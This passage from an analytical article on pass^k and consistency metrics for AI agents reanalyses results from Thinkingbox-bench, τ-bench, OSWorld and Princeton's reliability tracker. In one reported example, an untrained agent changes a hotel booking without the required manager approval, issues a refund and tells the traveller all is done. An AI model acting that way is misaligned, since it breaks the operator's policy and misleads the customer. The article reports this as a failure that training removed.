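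GPT-5.4's lead probably disappears long before k = 20. The width of the interval around an average depends on how much success rates differ between tasks, so the published intervals can be used to estimate pass^2. The estimate is roughly 55% for both models, which suggests that their pass^k curves cross at a k of about 2 or 3. By the same calculation, when a task is run twice, one run succeeds and the other fails about one time in five for GPT-5.4 and one time in fourteen for Astra.

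Some of Astra's 231 tasks probably have a true success rate of about 95% and happened to succeed on every run. But the same applies to GPT-5.4's 128 tasks, and luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 103.

### One row doesn't match the others

The last two columns of the table should differ for every model with mixed results on any task. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the pass^20 scores come from the plug-in estimator, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.95^20, or 36%. The researchers chose this formula because, with 20 runs and k = 20, the counting formula gives zero to every task with even one failure, so its scores don't separate weak models.

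The plug-in estimator's upward bias inflates GPT-5.4's score. The model solved 25.2% of the tasks in all 20 runs, but its many tasks with mixed results raise the published score to 30.6%. Astra has fewer such tasks, and they raise its score by only 1.3 points. Grok-4.3, at the bottom of the ranking, has a pass^20 of 0.7% even though it solved no task in all 20 runs.

Claude Opus 5's published score, however, is exactly its share of tasks with 20 successes, 241 of 507. The plug-in estimator is very unlikely to give that result, because Opus succeeded in about 60% of its runs on the 160 tasks where it had mixed results, and even one task with 19 successes would have added 0.07 percentage points. Its score most likely comes from the strict count and the other models' scores from the plug-in estimator. If Opus's mixed tasks contributed about as much per task as those of GPT-5.4 and Astra, its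 plug-in score would be 49% or 50%.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the reversal. Astra leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points on the plug-in scores and by 20 on the strict count. The plug-in lead is smaller because that method raises scores more for the model with more mixed results. Opus also stays ahead of Astra if both are scored the same way, though a lead of 241 tasks to 231 is too small to mean much.

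The revision also gives conflicting figures for some models. In its main results table, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 8.3% of car-insurance runs, but an appendix chart shows a failure rate of 85.3%, which would mean a 14.7% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has similar mismatches. The figures agree for the four models in the table above.

### Nearly equal averages

Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have average single-run scores less than a point apart. Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks on every run, while Kimi solved 68. But Kimi failed every run on only 31 tasks, the fewest of any model, while Astra failed every run on 147. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are also about a point apart on average, which the researchers consider within the margin of error, but Opus succeeded on every run for nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4.

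Faulty tasks can't explain most of the 147 tasks that Astra failed in all 20 runs. Kimi failed every run on only 31 tasks, so it solved at least 116 of those 147 at least once, which shows they were solvable. Astra seems to have made a fatal mistake in each run, though not necessarily the same one. It may sometimes have interpreted the policy in a way the grader doesn't accept. Each task has only one correct final database, so an agent that consistently produces a different one will score zero out of 20.

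Newer models are not always more reliable across repeated runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks every time and never solved 77; the counts were 128 and 45 for GPT-5.4, 82 and 67 for GPT-5.6-sol, and 231 and 147 for GPT-6 Astra. Between Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3, the average rose from 37.7% to 57.4%, but the number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed (411 and 408). Kimi-K3 solved more tasks every time and left fewer unsolved.

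These comparisons can't show why one model is more repeatable than another, because the models differ in too many ways. All the models in the table ran at a "medium" reasoning setting, but each company decides what "medium" means. The failure categories don't help much either. Failing to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup accounts for 97% of Astra's failures and 90% of GPT-5.4's, partly because a failed run goes into that category whenever it fits, even if another category fits too.

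The test set-up may also contribute. The researchers count a run as a failure if the connection to the model is permanently lost, regardless of what the agent had done by then. If this happened in 1% of runs, an otherwise flawless agent would still fail at least once on 18% of the tasks. An unreliable connection could therefore make a model look inconsistent. A limit on reply length, here 4,096 tokens, could have the opposite effect by making a wordy model fail the same long tasks every time. The gap between Astra and Kimi is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the published counts aren't enough to rule out a contribution from either.

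### Training on tasks with mixed results

Comparing the same model before and after training helps narrow down what causes differences in repeat success. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on the business tasks in Thinkingbox-bench before and after reinforcement learning. They changed only the model's weights and kept the tasks, tools and simulated user the same.

| | Before training | After training |
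|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 415 | 339 |
| Tasks solved in no runs | 54 | 61 |
| pass@20 | 89.3% | 88.0% |

The counts after training come from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's release of the training code. The average rose by nine points and the number of tasks the model solved every time nearly tripled, but the number it solved at least once fell from 453 to 446.

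This fits the curves mentioned earlier, in which Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant change in pass@5 or pass@20 but higher pass^5 and pass^20. They tested only the pass@k differences for significance, but the counts are enough to check pass^20. The share of tasks with 20 successes rose from 7.5% to 21.1%. The 95% interval for the increase is about 9 to 18 points, even when calculated cautiously by treating the two sets of results as unrelated.

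So the gain came mainly from tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. In *ThinkingBox* (2026), a post on a Microsoft website, Kundu and Milletarì describe one such task. A traveller wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval before any change. The untrained model changed the booking anyway in 15 of 20 runs, issued a refund and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and the payments unchanged in all 20 runs. The researchers picked this example, so it may not be typical, but it shows how training can turn occasional success into consistent success.

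Coverage changed little overall, but tasks moved in both directions. Milletarì and Kundu count 35 tasks that the model never solved before or after training. Given the totals, 19 tasks must have gone from no successes to at least one, and 26 from at least one to none. Some of these switches are surely luck, since a task with a true success rate of 3% has about an even chance of producing no success in 20 runs. Over the whole benchmark, the success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

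Microsoft's researchers selected the training tasks in a way that made this outcome likely. They ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task, estimated its success rate, and dropped the task if the rate was most likely below 8% or at least 90%. That left 187 tasks, none of them in the benchmark. They then trained the model with a method called GRPO, in which the model attempted each task in groups of eight runs and was reinforced for whatever the better runs in a group had done. Groups in which all eight runs succeeded or all eight failed offered nothing to compare, so the researchers replaced them with others. The model therefore learned only from tasks that it solved on some attempts and not on others, and its biggest improvement was in solving such tasks more often.

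The comparison therefore shows that this training run made the model more repeatable, but it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to solve new tasks. A different selection of tasks might have widened coverage. The researchers also trained two other Qwen models with a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Their averages rose by 20 and 8 points, but the paper doesn't report their pass^20 after training.

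It is also unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other work. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's announcement described the benchmark as a test on domains unlike those in training, while the code's documentation describes it as unseen tasks from the same workflow domains. The training tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how similar they are to the benchmark tasks.

### A stronger model for diagnosing outages

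Changing the model can have a similar effect to this training run. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look for the cause of failures in large online services. These services consist of many small programs that call one another, and the one that breaks is often not the one that reports errors. In one case, the inventory program stopped receiving requests, but the visible errors came from the shopping cart program, which could no longer reach it. An agent gets the logs and measurements from before and during the incident, and a run succeeds if the agent's first answer names the program that caused the failure.

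The benchmark has 90 such cases from eight public data sets. Bi and colleagues ran two agents three times on each case, first with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and then with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. One agent searches the data with database queries. The other is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs.

| Result over three runs | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, query agent | 68.5% | 84.1% |
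| Average success rate, Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Cases solved in some runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

With the stronger model, the share of cases an agent solved at least once in three runs (pass@3) rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share it solved in all three (pass^3) rose from about half to about four-fifths. Most of the increase in the averages therefore came from cases Luna had solved in one or two of three runs.

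A higher average doesn't guarantee consistent results across repeated runs. If every case had been equally hard for Codex with Sol, an 87% average would still have left about a third of the cases with mixed results. Its failures were instead concentrated in a small number of cases, much as Astra's were in Thinkingbox-bench.

Three runs are too few to find rare failures, however. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a case will have mixed results only 27% of the time over three runs, compared with 88% over 20 runs. Sol's 7–8% therefore can't be compared with the 25% of tasks on which Astra had mixed results, and more runs would have uncovered more unreliable cases for both Luna and Sol.

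For Luna, even the averages varied from pass to pass. Codex succeeded on 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three passes through the benchmark, while the query agent's results ranged from 66% to 71%. With only one pass of each, either agent could have scored higher.

Bi and colleagues kept the agent software and the reasoning setting the same, so the improvement must come from the change of model. But Sol and Luna differ in more than one way, and the study can't show which difference matters. More reasoning is one possible explanation. Raising Luna's reasoning setting from medium to the maximum increased the average by only a few points, but the researchers ran Luna at that setting only once, so the effect on repeatability is unknown.

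Changing the software had a different effect from changing the model. Bi and colleagues also gave Luna all its evidence in a single prompt, with no tools. Luna failed 26% of the cases in all three runs, compared with 14–16% for the two agents that could investigate for themselves, while the share of cases with mixed results was about the same. Fixed rules chose what went into the prompt, for instance by leaving out any measurement that hadn't changed. If the rules omit the decisive clue, the model never sees it and will probably fail that case in every run.

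## What changes from one run to the next

Pass^k assumes k independent runs of the same task, but evaluators choose how random the model's output is, how much the simulated user improvises, how clearly the request is worded and whether the tools ever break. These choices can move a score by more than ten points without any change to the model.

### What may vary and what must be reset

"The same task" means every run has the same true success rate, θ. "Independent" means the result of one run doesn't affect the result of another. The chance that all k runs succeed is θ^k only if both conditions hold.

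Runs of the same task can differ in the words that the agent and the simulated user generate. Tools and timing can also vary, for example when a web page loads slowly or the company hosting the model drops a request. In τ-bench only the words vary, because its tools are program functions that always return the same result for the same call on the same database.

Anything a run changes has to be reset before the next run. If the changes remained, the next run could even pass without doing any work. *Thinkingbox*, the software behind *One Success Isn't Reliability*, restores the database and opens a new tool session for every attempt, so no two attempts share database rows, cached tool results or side effects.

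### The same k under different settings

For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated user's to 1. Thinkingbox-bench sets the agent's to 1 and the simulated user's to 0.3. Its simulated user sends a fixed opening message and then has little room to improvise. It answers only what the agent asks, copies names, dates and numbers word for word from its instructions, and says "I don't know" if it can't answer any of the agent's questions. In 5,843 of a sample of 15,000 Thinkingbox-bench conversations, the simulated user said nothing after the opening message, so all the variation in those runs came from the agent and its tools.

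A pass^8 on τ-bench therefore mostly reflects how well an agent that always picks its likeliest token handles eight versions of the conversation. On Thinkingbox-bench, it mostly reflects how often the agent's own random choices cause it to make mistakes. An agent that misreads one phrasing of a request fails on τ-bench whenever the simulated user chooses that phrasing, but with a fixed opening message it fails either every time or never. An agent that occasionally draws an unlikely, wrong tool call makes that mistake at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0. The same model could have a different pass^8 under each set of conditions, even on identical tasks.

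Evaluators can't always remove this difference, because some developers don't let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's interface for o3-pro doesn't accept a temperature setting, and GPT-5 has to run at a temperature of 1.

Even at temperature 0, rounding differences can make runs diverge. Batch-invariant inference prevents the differences caused by batching, by making the model's arithmetic independent of the other requests a processor handles at the same time. But the agent's input may still differ between runs, because it includes the results its tools return.

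### Sampling, unclear instructions and changing plans

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of variation matter most. It uses OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

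For the main experiments, they ran each of 361 tasks three times, changed one thing and ran the tasks three times again. They compared the results task by task. Their main test, McNemar's, counts the tasks that newly succeed in all three runs (b) and the tasks that no longer do (c):

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The difference b − c is the change in pass^3 multiplied by the number of tasks, but the test also accounts for how many tasks moved each way. A net gain of 20 tasks is significant if 20 improved and none got worse (χ² = 20), but not if 120 improved and 100 got worse (χ² = 1.8). Wilcoxon's test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two.

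To test the effect of sampling, the researchers compared ordinary sampling with temperature 0 and batch-invariant inference on three fairly small open models. In another version, the model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then followed that plan in every run. Each cell below gives pass^1, then pass^3.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 and a fixed plan |
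|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Temperature 0 raised pass^3 by about five points for OpenCUA and UI-TARS and lowered it by almost six for Qwen. All three changes were significant. Pass^3 was still 8 to 13 points below pass^1, though the two would have been equal if the agents had become fully repeatable. With batch-invariant inference, the same input should always produce the same output, so the remaining differences between runs presumably began on the screen, perhaps because a window opened a moment later in one run. The fixed plan undid most of Qwen's loss but also most of UI-TARS's gain.

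The other experiments used stronger models, and this table shows their pass^3.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Different desktop appearance in two of the three runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
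| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5's score in the top row may be about a point too high, because the task counts that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report imply 44.3%.

The changes to the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone were meant to be cosmetic, but Claude lost a net 20 tasks, a significant drop. GPT-5 lost 10, which could be chance, and Kimi lost one.

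Clearer instructions helped all three models. One original task was "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for all future documents, but the grader accepts only the second. An agent that switches between the two readings from run to run looks unreliable even if it carries out each one perfectly. To remove such ambiguities, the researchers had GPT-5 read each task's grading code and rewrite the instruction to include whatever the grader required. They then corrected 25 rewrites by hand, of which 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial.

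The rewriting raised Claude's pass^1 by 2.9 points and its pass^3 by 6.1, which means much of the benefit was in repeatability. It raised Kimi's pass^1 by 4.7 points and its pass^3 by 2.5. Kimi's net gain of nine tasks wasn't statistically significant, so by the formula at least 16 tasks improved and at least seven got worse.

Some of these gains came from working around a bad grader. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its grader accepts exactly three. With the instruction rewritten to ask for three, the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. The original request was already clear, so this gain isn't evidence about the effect of ambiguity.

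The plans based on earlier runs came from comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. They helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi, but Claude did worse with them at first. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often works by writing code, and the screenshots used in the comparison don't always show the code's effects.

Every change that raised the stronger models' pass^3 gave them information from the grader. The clarified instructions came from the grader's code, the retries depended on its verdicts, and the plans came from runs it had already graded. Someone using an agent on a new task has no grader, so these results are better evidence of why runs fail than of how to prevent failures. The two changes that didn't need the grader, temperature 0 and a fixed plan, had mixed results, and only on the smaller models.

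### Reworded requests and failing tools

The computer-use study altered the desktops in only one of its several experiments, while *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) focuses on disturbances like these. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, such as booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris. It rewords the requests at two strengths. The lighter version uses synonyms, other date formats and a different order, while the stronger one also paraphrases, adds irrelevant details and includes corrections. Separately, it makes some tool calls fail or return bad data, about 17.5% of them in the tests.

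With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the stronger rewording. Gupta labels the first figure pass@1 in one place and pass^2 in another. It must be pass@1, because 155 successes in the 160 runs with the original wording give 96.9%, while no whole number of successful pairs out of 80 does. Gupta also concludes that limits on how often an agent may call a tool do more damage than timeouts, but 75 of 80 runs succeeded with the limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, a difference of only four runs. The study's design is more useful than its numbers because it covers so few tasks, two older models and only two runs per condition.

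A test with reworded requests may or may not still measure pass^k, depending on how it assigns the wordings to runs. Suppose an agent always succeeds with one wording of a request and always fails with another.

| How the evaluator uses the two wordings | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|
| Each run picks a wording at random | 25% |
| Each wording counts as a separate task with two runs | 50% |
| One run uses each wording, and both must succeed | 0% |

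The top two rows are both pass^k in the original sense, applied to differently defined tasks. τ-bench works like the top row, since its simulated user rewords the request at random. The bottom row isn't pass^k in that sense, because the two runs have different success rates and there is no single θ to raise to the power k. The computer-use study's scores with altered desktops are like the bottom row. They show whether an agent succeeds across a particular set of conditions, but they aren't comparable with an ordinary pass^3.

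The definition of pass^k still holds when tools fail at random, as long as every run has the same chance of encountering a fault. The score then describes the agent and its unreliable tools together. But Gupta's list includes faults that retrying can't fix, such as a changed data format or out-of-date data. If a fault makes success impossible, even a perfect agent will fail, so the score doesn't measure only the agent's reliability.

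### Wrong answer keys and random faults

Benchmarks also contain unintended faults. Their effect on the curve depends on whether they affect the same tasks in every run or occur at random. If 10% of tasks have an answer key that no correct run can match, a perfect agent scores 90% at both k = 1 and k = 20, so the wrong keys lower the whole curve without making it steeper.

Random faults make pass^k fall faster as k increases. If 3% of runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, a perfect agent scores 97% at k = 1, 78% at k = 8 (0.97^8), and 54% at k = 20. The same faults multiply an imperfect agent's true pass^k by 0.97^k, so a measured pass^8 of 40% would correspond to a true value of about 51%.

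This calculation assumes that faults occur independently in each run. Suppose instead that an evaluator runs each task eight times at once, and outages ruin all eight runs on 3% of tasks. The perfect agent's pass^8 is then 97%. If vague wording instead spoils half the runs on 6% of tasks, the average fault rate is still 3%, but the agent's pass^8 is about 94%. The average fault rate is therefore not enough to correct a published curve.

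τ-bench's airline domain shows how common faulty tasks can be. Of its 50 tasks, 24 have known problems, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. The excluded tasks include some with wrong passenger details in the answer key and some that refer to dates already in the past, which makes the requested action impossible. In others, the key requires something that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that isn't eligible for cancellation. On a task like that, an agent that follows the rules in every run always fails, while one that sometimes breaks them may sometimes pass.

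The full set and the cleaned set, which leaves out 24 tasks, each have results for 13 agents. Average accuracy is 44% on the full set and 62% on the cleaned set, and the best scores are 58.8% and 83.1%. If the same 13 agents were tested on both, they must have succeeded in about a quarter of their runs on the excluded tasks. Four agents also scored above 52% on the full set, which is the most an agent could score if it failed every run of the 24 excluded tasks. So at least some of those tasks don't fit the simple case of a wrong key that fails every run.

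Princeton also scores how often repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, whether success or failure. This score averages 0.52 on both sets. Removing the faulty tasks therefore made the agents look much more successful but, on average, no more consistent. That is roughly what one would expect if the faults mostly lowered the curve, though the consistency score rose for some agents and fell for others.

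### Mistakes by the simulated user

A simulated user can introduce random faults by inventing or contradicting facts. To measure how often this happens, the Thinkingbox researchers audited 19,390 simulated-user replies. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled each reply separately and debated the ones they disagreed on. They flagged replies that contradicted the evidence or made an unsupported claim that could affect the outcome, such as a false identity or an approval nobody had given.

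The models flagged 6.3% of replies, which is probably too high. Two people independently reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies without seeing the models' labels. Both found all 60 unflagged replies fine, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 flags and the other only 30. If about half of all the flags are correct, roughly 3% of replies contain a real problem. The true share could be higher, because 60 unflagged replies are too few to rule out missed errors among more than 18,000.

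For pass^k, the share of affected runs matters more than the share of affected replies. Of the 15,000 sampled conversations, 895 (6%) contained at least one flagged reply. Halving that again gives about 3%, the same as in the calculation above, but a perfect agent wouldn't necessarily score 54% at k = 20, because some invented facts do no harm and an agent may notice the mistake or get the right result anyway.

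The errors also aren't spread evenly across agents. The models flagged 0.4% of the simulated user's replies to one Qwen model and 23.9% of its replies to GPT-5.2, possibly because some agents ask for more information that the simulated user doesn't have, which gives it more chances to make something up. The human reviewers didn't check the rates for individual models, so the gap could also reflect errors in the flagging. But if the gap is real, the same weakness in the simulated user lowers some agents' scores much more than others'.

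Technical errors also count as failures. They ended 0.7% of the audited conversations in which the simulated user replied at least once (63 of 9,157), even though the software retries a request up to five times after certain temporary server errors. If technical errors occurred at random at that rate, an otherwise perfect agent would fail at least once in 20 runs on about 13% of tasks.

### Simulated users and real people

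A simulated user may behave unlike a real customer even if it never makes things up. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gap may be noise, since the averages come from three runs with standard deviations of more than three points. A newer customer model may also have seen the benchmark during training.

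Real people then replaced the simulated customer on 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. GPT-4o succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with participants in the United States. It succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five.

The result for the hardest tasks is partly a selection effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks probably looked impossible only by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but each difficulty level had only three tasks.

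People also caused different failures than simulated customers did. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each and blamed the user alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people. The 40% is far higher than the one in ten that Yao and colleagues traced to faulty customer instructions, but the newer study also counted other customer mistakes and chose its tasks to cover all levels of difficulty. In either case, a good part of the variation between runs may have nothing to do with the agent's competence.

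Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in which 451 people played the customer across all 165 retail and airline tasks. They compared these people with 31 simulated users. Three separate groups covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. On their 100-point scale of similarity to human behaviour and judgements, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes the tasks easier and inflates success rates.

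Repeated runs with a simulated customer are more alike than runs with real customers would be, because resampling one simulated customer eight times doesn't reproduce how success rates vary among real customers. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For Black speakers aged 55 or over, the rate was 33.4%.

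## Whether pass^k measures consistency or accuracy

Pass^k can give almost the same score to a perfectly consistent agent and a highly inconsistent one, although researchers often describe it as a measure of consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that it measures "strict consistency". An agent that fails every run of every task is perfectly consistent, because its results never vary, and its pass^k is zero. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on every task is as inconsistent as possible, and its pass^8 is 0.4%. With eight runs of each of 100 tasks, both agents would most likely score zero.

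A low pass^k can mean that an agent rarely succeeds, that its results vary, or both. A high pass^k is less ambiguous because pass^k can't exceed pass^1. An agent with a pass^8 of 90% must succeed at least 90% of the time, and its results can't vary much.

Pass/fail results on a single task can't distinguish accuracy from consistency, because the success rate θ also determines how much the results vary. If θ rises from 80% to 90%, pass^8 rises from 17% to 43%, and the chance that two runs disagree falls from 32% to 18%. Measuring consistency separately requires comparing results across tasks.

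### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, wanted measures of reliability that don't depend on how capable an agent is. One of the twelve they propose is outcome consistency, which gives repeated failure the same credit as repeated success. For a task with an observed success rate of p (successes divided by runs), it is

outcome consistency = 1 − p × (1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

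The fraction is the variance of the results divided by its maximum, 0.25. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Suppose an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times, and approves it three times and denies it twice. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24, so the task scores 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 0.04. If denial is correct, p is 0.4 and the score is the same. Four matching decisions would score 0.36, and five would score 1, whether the decisions were right or wrong.

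The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which divided the variance by the largest variance possible for a task with that success rate. When results can only be pass or fail, each success rate allows only one variance, so this ratio carries no information, even though the division seems like a good way to remove the effect of accuracy. The preprint also estimated the variance with a small-sample correction that made the ratio 1.25 for any task with mixed results in five runs. The resulting score was negative, and the software replaced it with zero.

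Outcome consistency was therefore just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, credits four readers with spotting the mistake. The average of 0.52 for 13 agents on the cleaned airline tasks predates the correction, so on average an agent's runs all agreed on about half of the tasks.

The corrected score still depends on accuracy. The straight-line argument that gives pass^k its lower limit also applies to this curve, so the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks can't be lower than (2 × pass^1 − 1)². An agent with a success rate of either 95% or 5% must score at least 0.81, but one that succeeds half the time could score anything from 0 to 1.

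The 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, which combines two benchmarks, show this pattern. The four that succeed more than 74% of the time score 0.81 to 0.87 on outcome consistency. The eight with success rates between 44% and 72% score 0.55 to 0.73. The weakest agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80. An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% would probably score lower on consistency halfway through than at the start or end.

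Dividing the average variance within tasks by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy does work for a whole benchmark. One minus this ratio is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, which Mustahsan and others (2025) have applied to agents. However, it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Adding some trivial and impossible tasks would usually raise it without any change in the agent.

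### Slow gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, made a fifth of tool calls fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

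Accuracy (the paper's term for the single-run success rate) rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely, but their consistency improved little.

The comparison between overall reliability and accuracy is somewhat indirect because outcome consistency makes up only about a ninth of the overall reliability score. Overall reliability is the average of three scores, for consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, and the rest depends on whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources in each run.

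Robustness, another third of the total, is an agent's success rate under disturbed conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. Every agent on the tracker scores at least 0.84, so scores have little room to rise. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Some of the lag comes from these narrower scales.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. A simpler explanation for outcome consistency may be that smaller models have more tasks that they fail on every run. These doubts weaken the paper's main claim but don't refute it. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more repeatable results, but repeated success can increase even when the consistency score stays flat.

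### Three agents on the airline tasks

Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard from before the correction, lists an outcome consistency of 0.69 for an agent with 32.1% accuracy and 0.65 for one with 80.8% accuracy. Under the old formula, these scores mean that all runs had the same outcome on 18 of the 26 tasks for the first agent and 17 for the second, so the less accurate agent leads by one task.

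The lead may not even be fair, because this agent seems to have had only three runs per task. Its accuracy of 32.1% matches 25 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of 26 tasks, but five runs of each task can't produce that figure. Most of the other agents' scores fit five runs and not three. With fewer runs, it is more likely that all of them have the same outcome. On a task with a θ of 80%, this happens 52% of the time with three runs and only 33% with five.

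The current results come from Princeton University's pages for *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku*. Their figures also fit three runs per task instead of the five described in the paper. If each task was run three times, the other columns can be calculated from the published accuracy and outcome consistency.

| Agent | Accuracy (pass^1) | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | pass^2 | pass^3 |
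|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 73.1% | 69% or 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 52.6% | 46% or 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 11.5% | 4% to 12% |

These agents have similar outcome consistency scores but very different pass^2 and pass^3 scores. GPT-5.5 fails exactly as often as Claude 3 Haiku succeeds, so their accuracies are equally far from 50% and have the same effect on their outcome consistency scores. Those scores differ because one agent had mixed results on two more tasks than the other, which is too small a difference to show that either agent is more consistent.

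Pass^2 equals pass^1 minus half the chance that two runs of a task disagree, so a lead on pass^2 splits exactly into an accuracy part and a consistency part. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 20.5 points on pass^2, with 19.2 points coming from higher accuracy and 1.3 from more consistent results. Reading pass^2 as a consistency score would make GPT-5.5 look far more consistent, even though the two agents' counts of tasks with mixed results differ by only one.

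The number of runs also affects the outcome consistency score. The Princeton researchers deliberately chose to describe the observed runs rather than estimate the agent's underlying variance. As a result, an agent with a 50% chance on every task, whose true outcome consistency is 0, would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. The plug-in estimator of pass^k has the same problem.

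### The gap, the ratio and G-Pass@k

Rabanser and colleagues also point to the gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign of inconsistency. On a single task, the gap is 1 − θ^k − (1 − θ)^k, the chance that k runs include at least one success and at least one failure. It is zero for an agent that always fails, as a measure of inconsistency should be. But it doesn't show whether the agent usually succeeds or usually fails, because a task with a θ of 10% has the same gap as a task with a θ of 90%.

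The gap also grows with k. Over two runs, a task with a θ of 99% contributes about 2 points and a task with a θ of 50% contributes 50. Over 500 runs, both contribute more than 99 points. A large gap at high k may therefore come from many tasks on which the agent almost never fails.

The ratio of pass^k to pass^1 is the chance that the next k − 1 runs of a task succeed, given that the first run did. It leaves out tasks that the agent never solves, so an agent that solves only one task in a hundred, but solves it every time, gets 100%. The ratio is undefined for an agent that always fails, because both values are zero. Dividing by pass^1 also doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. If every task has the same success rate θ, the ratio is θ^(k−1), which still rises with θ.

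Liu and others proposed G-Pass@k in 2024 for mathematics problems. It relaxes the demand for success in every run and counts a group of k runs as a pass if at least a chosen share of them succeed. If the share works out at m successes or more, the estimate for a task with c successes in n runs is

sum over j from m to k of C(c,j) × C(n−c,k−j) / C(n,k)

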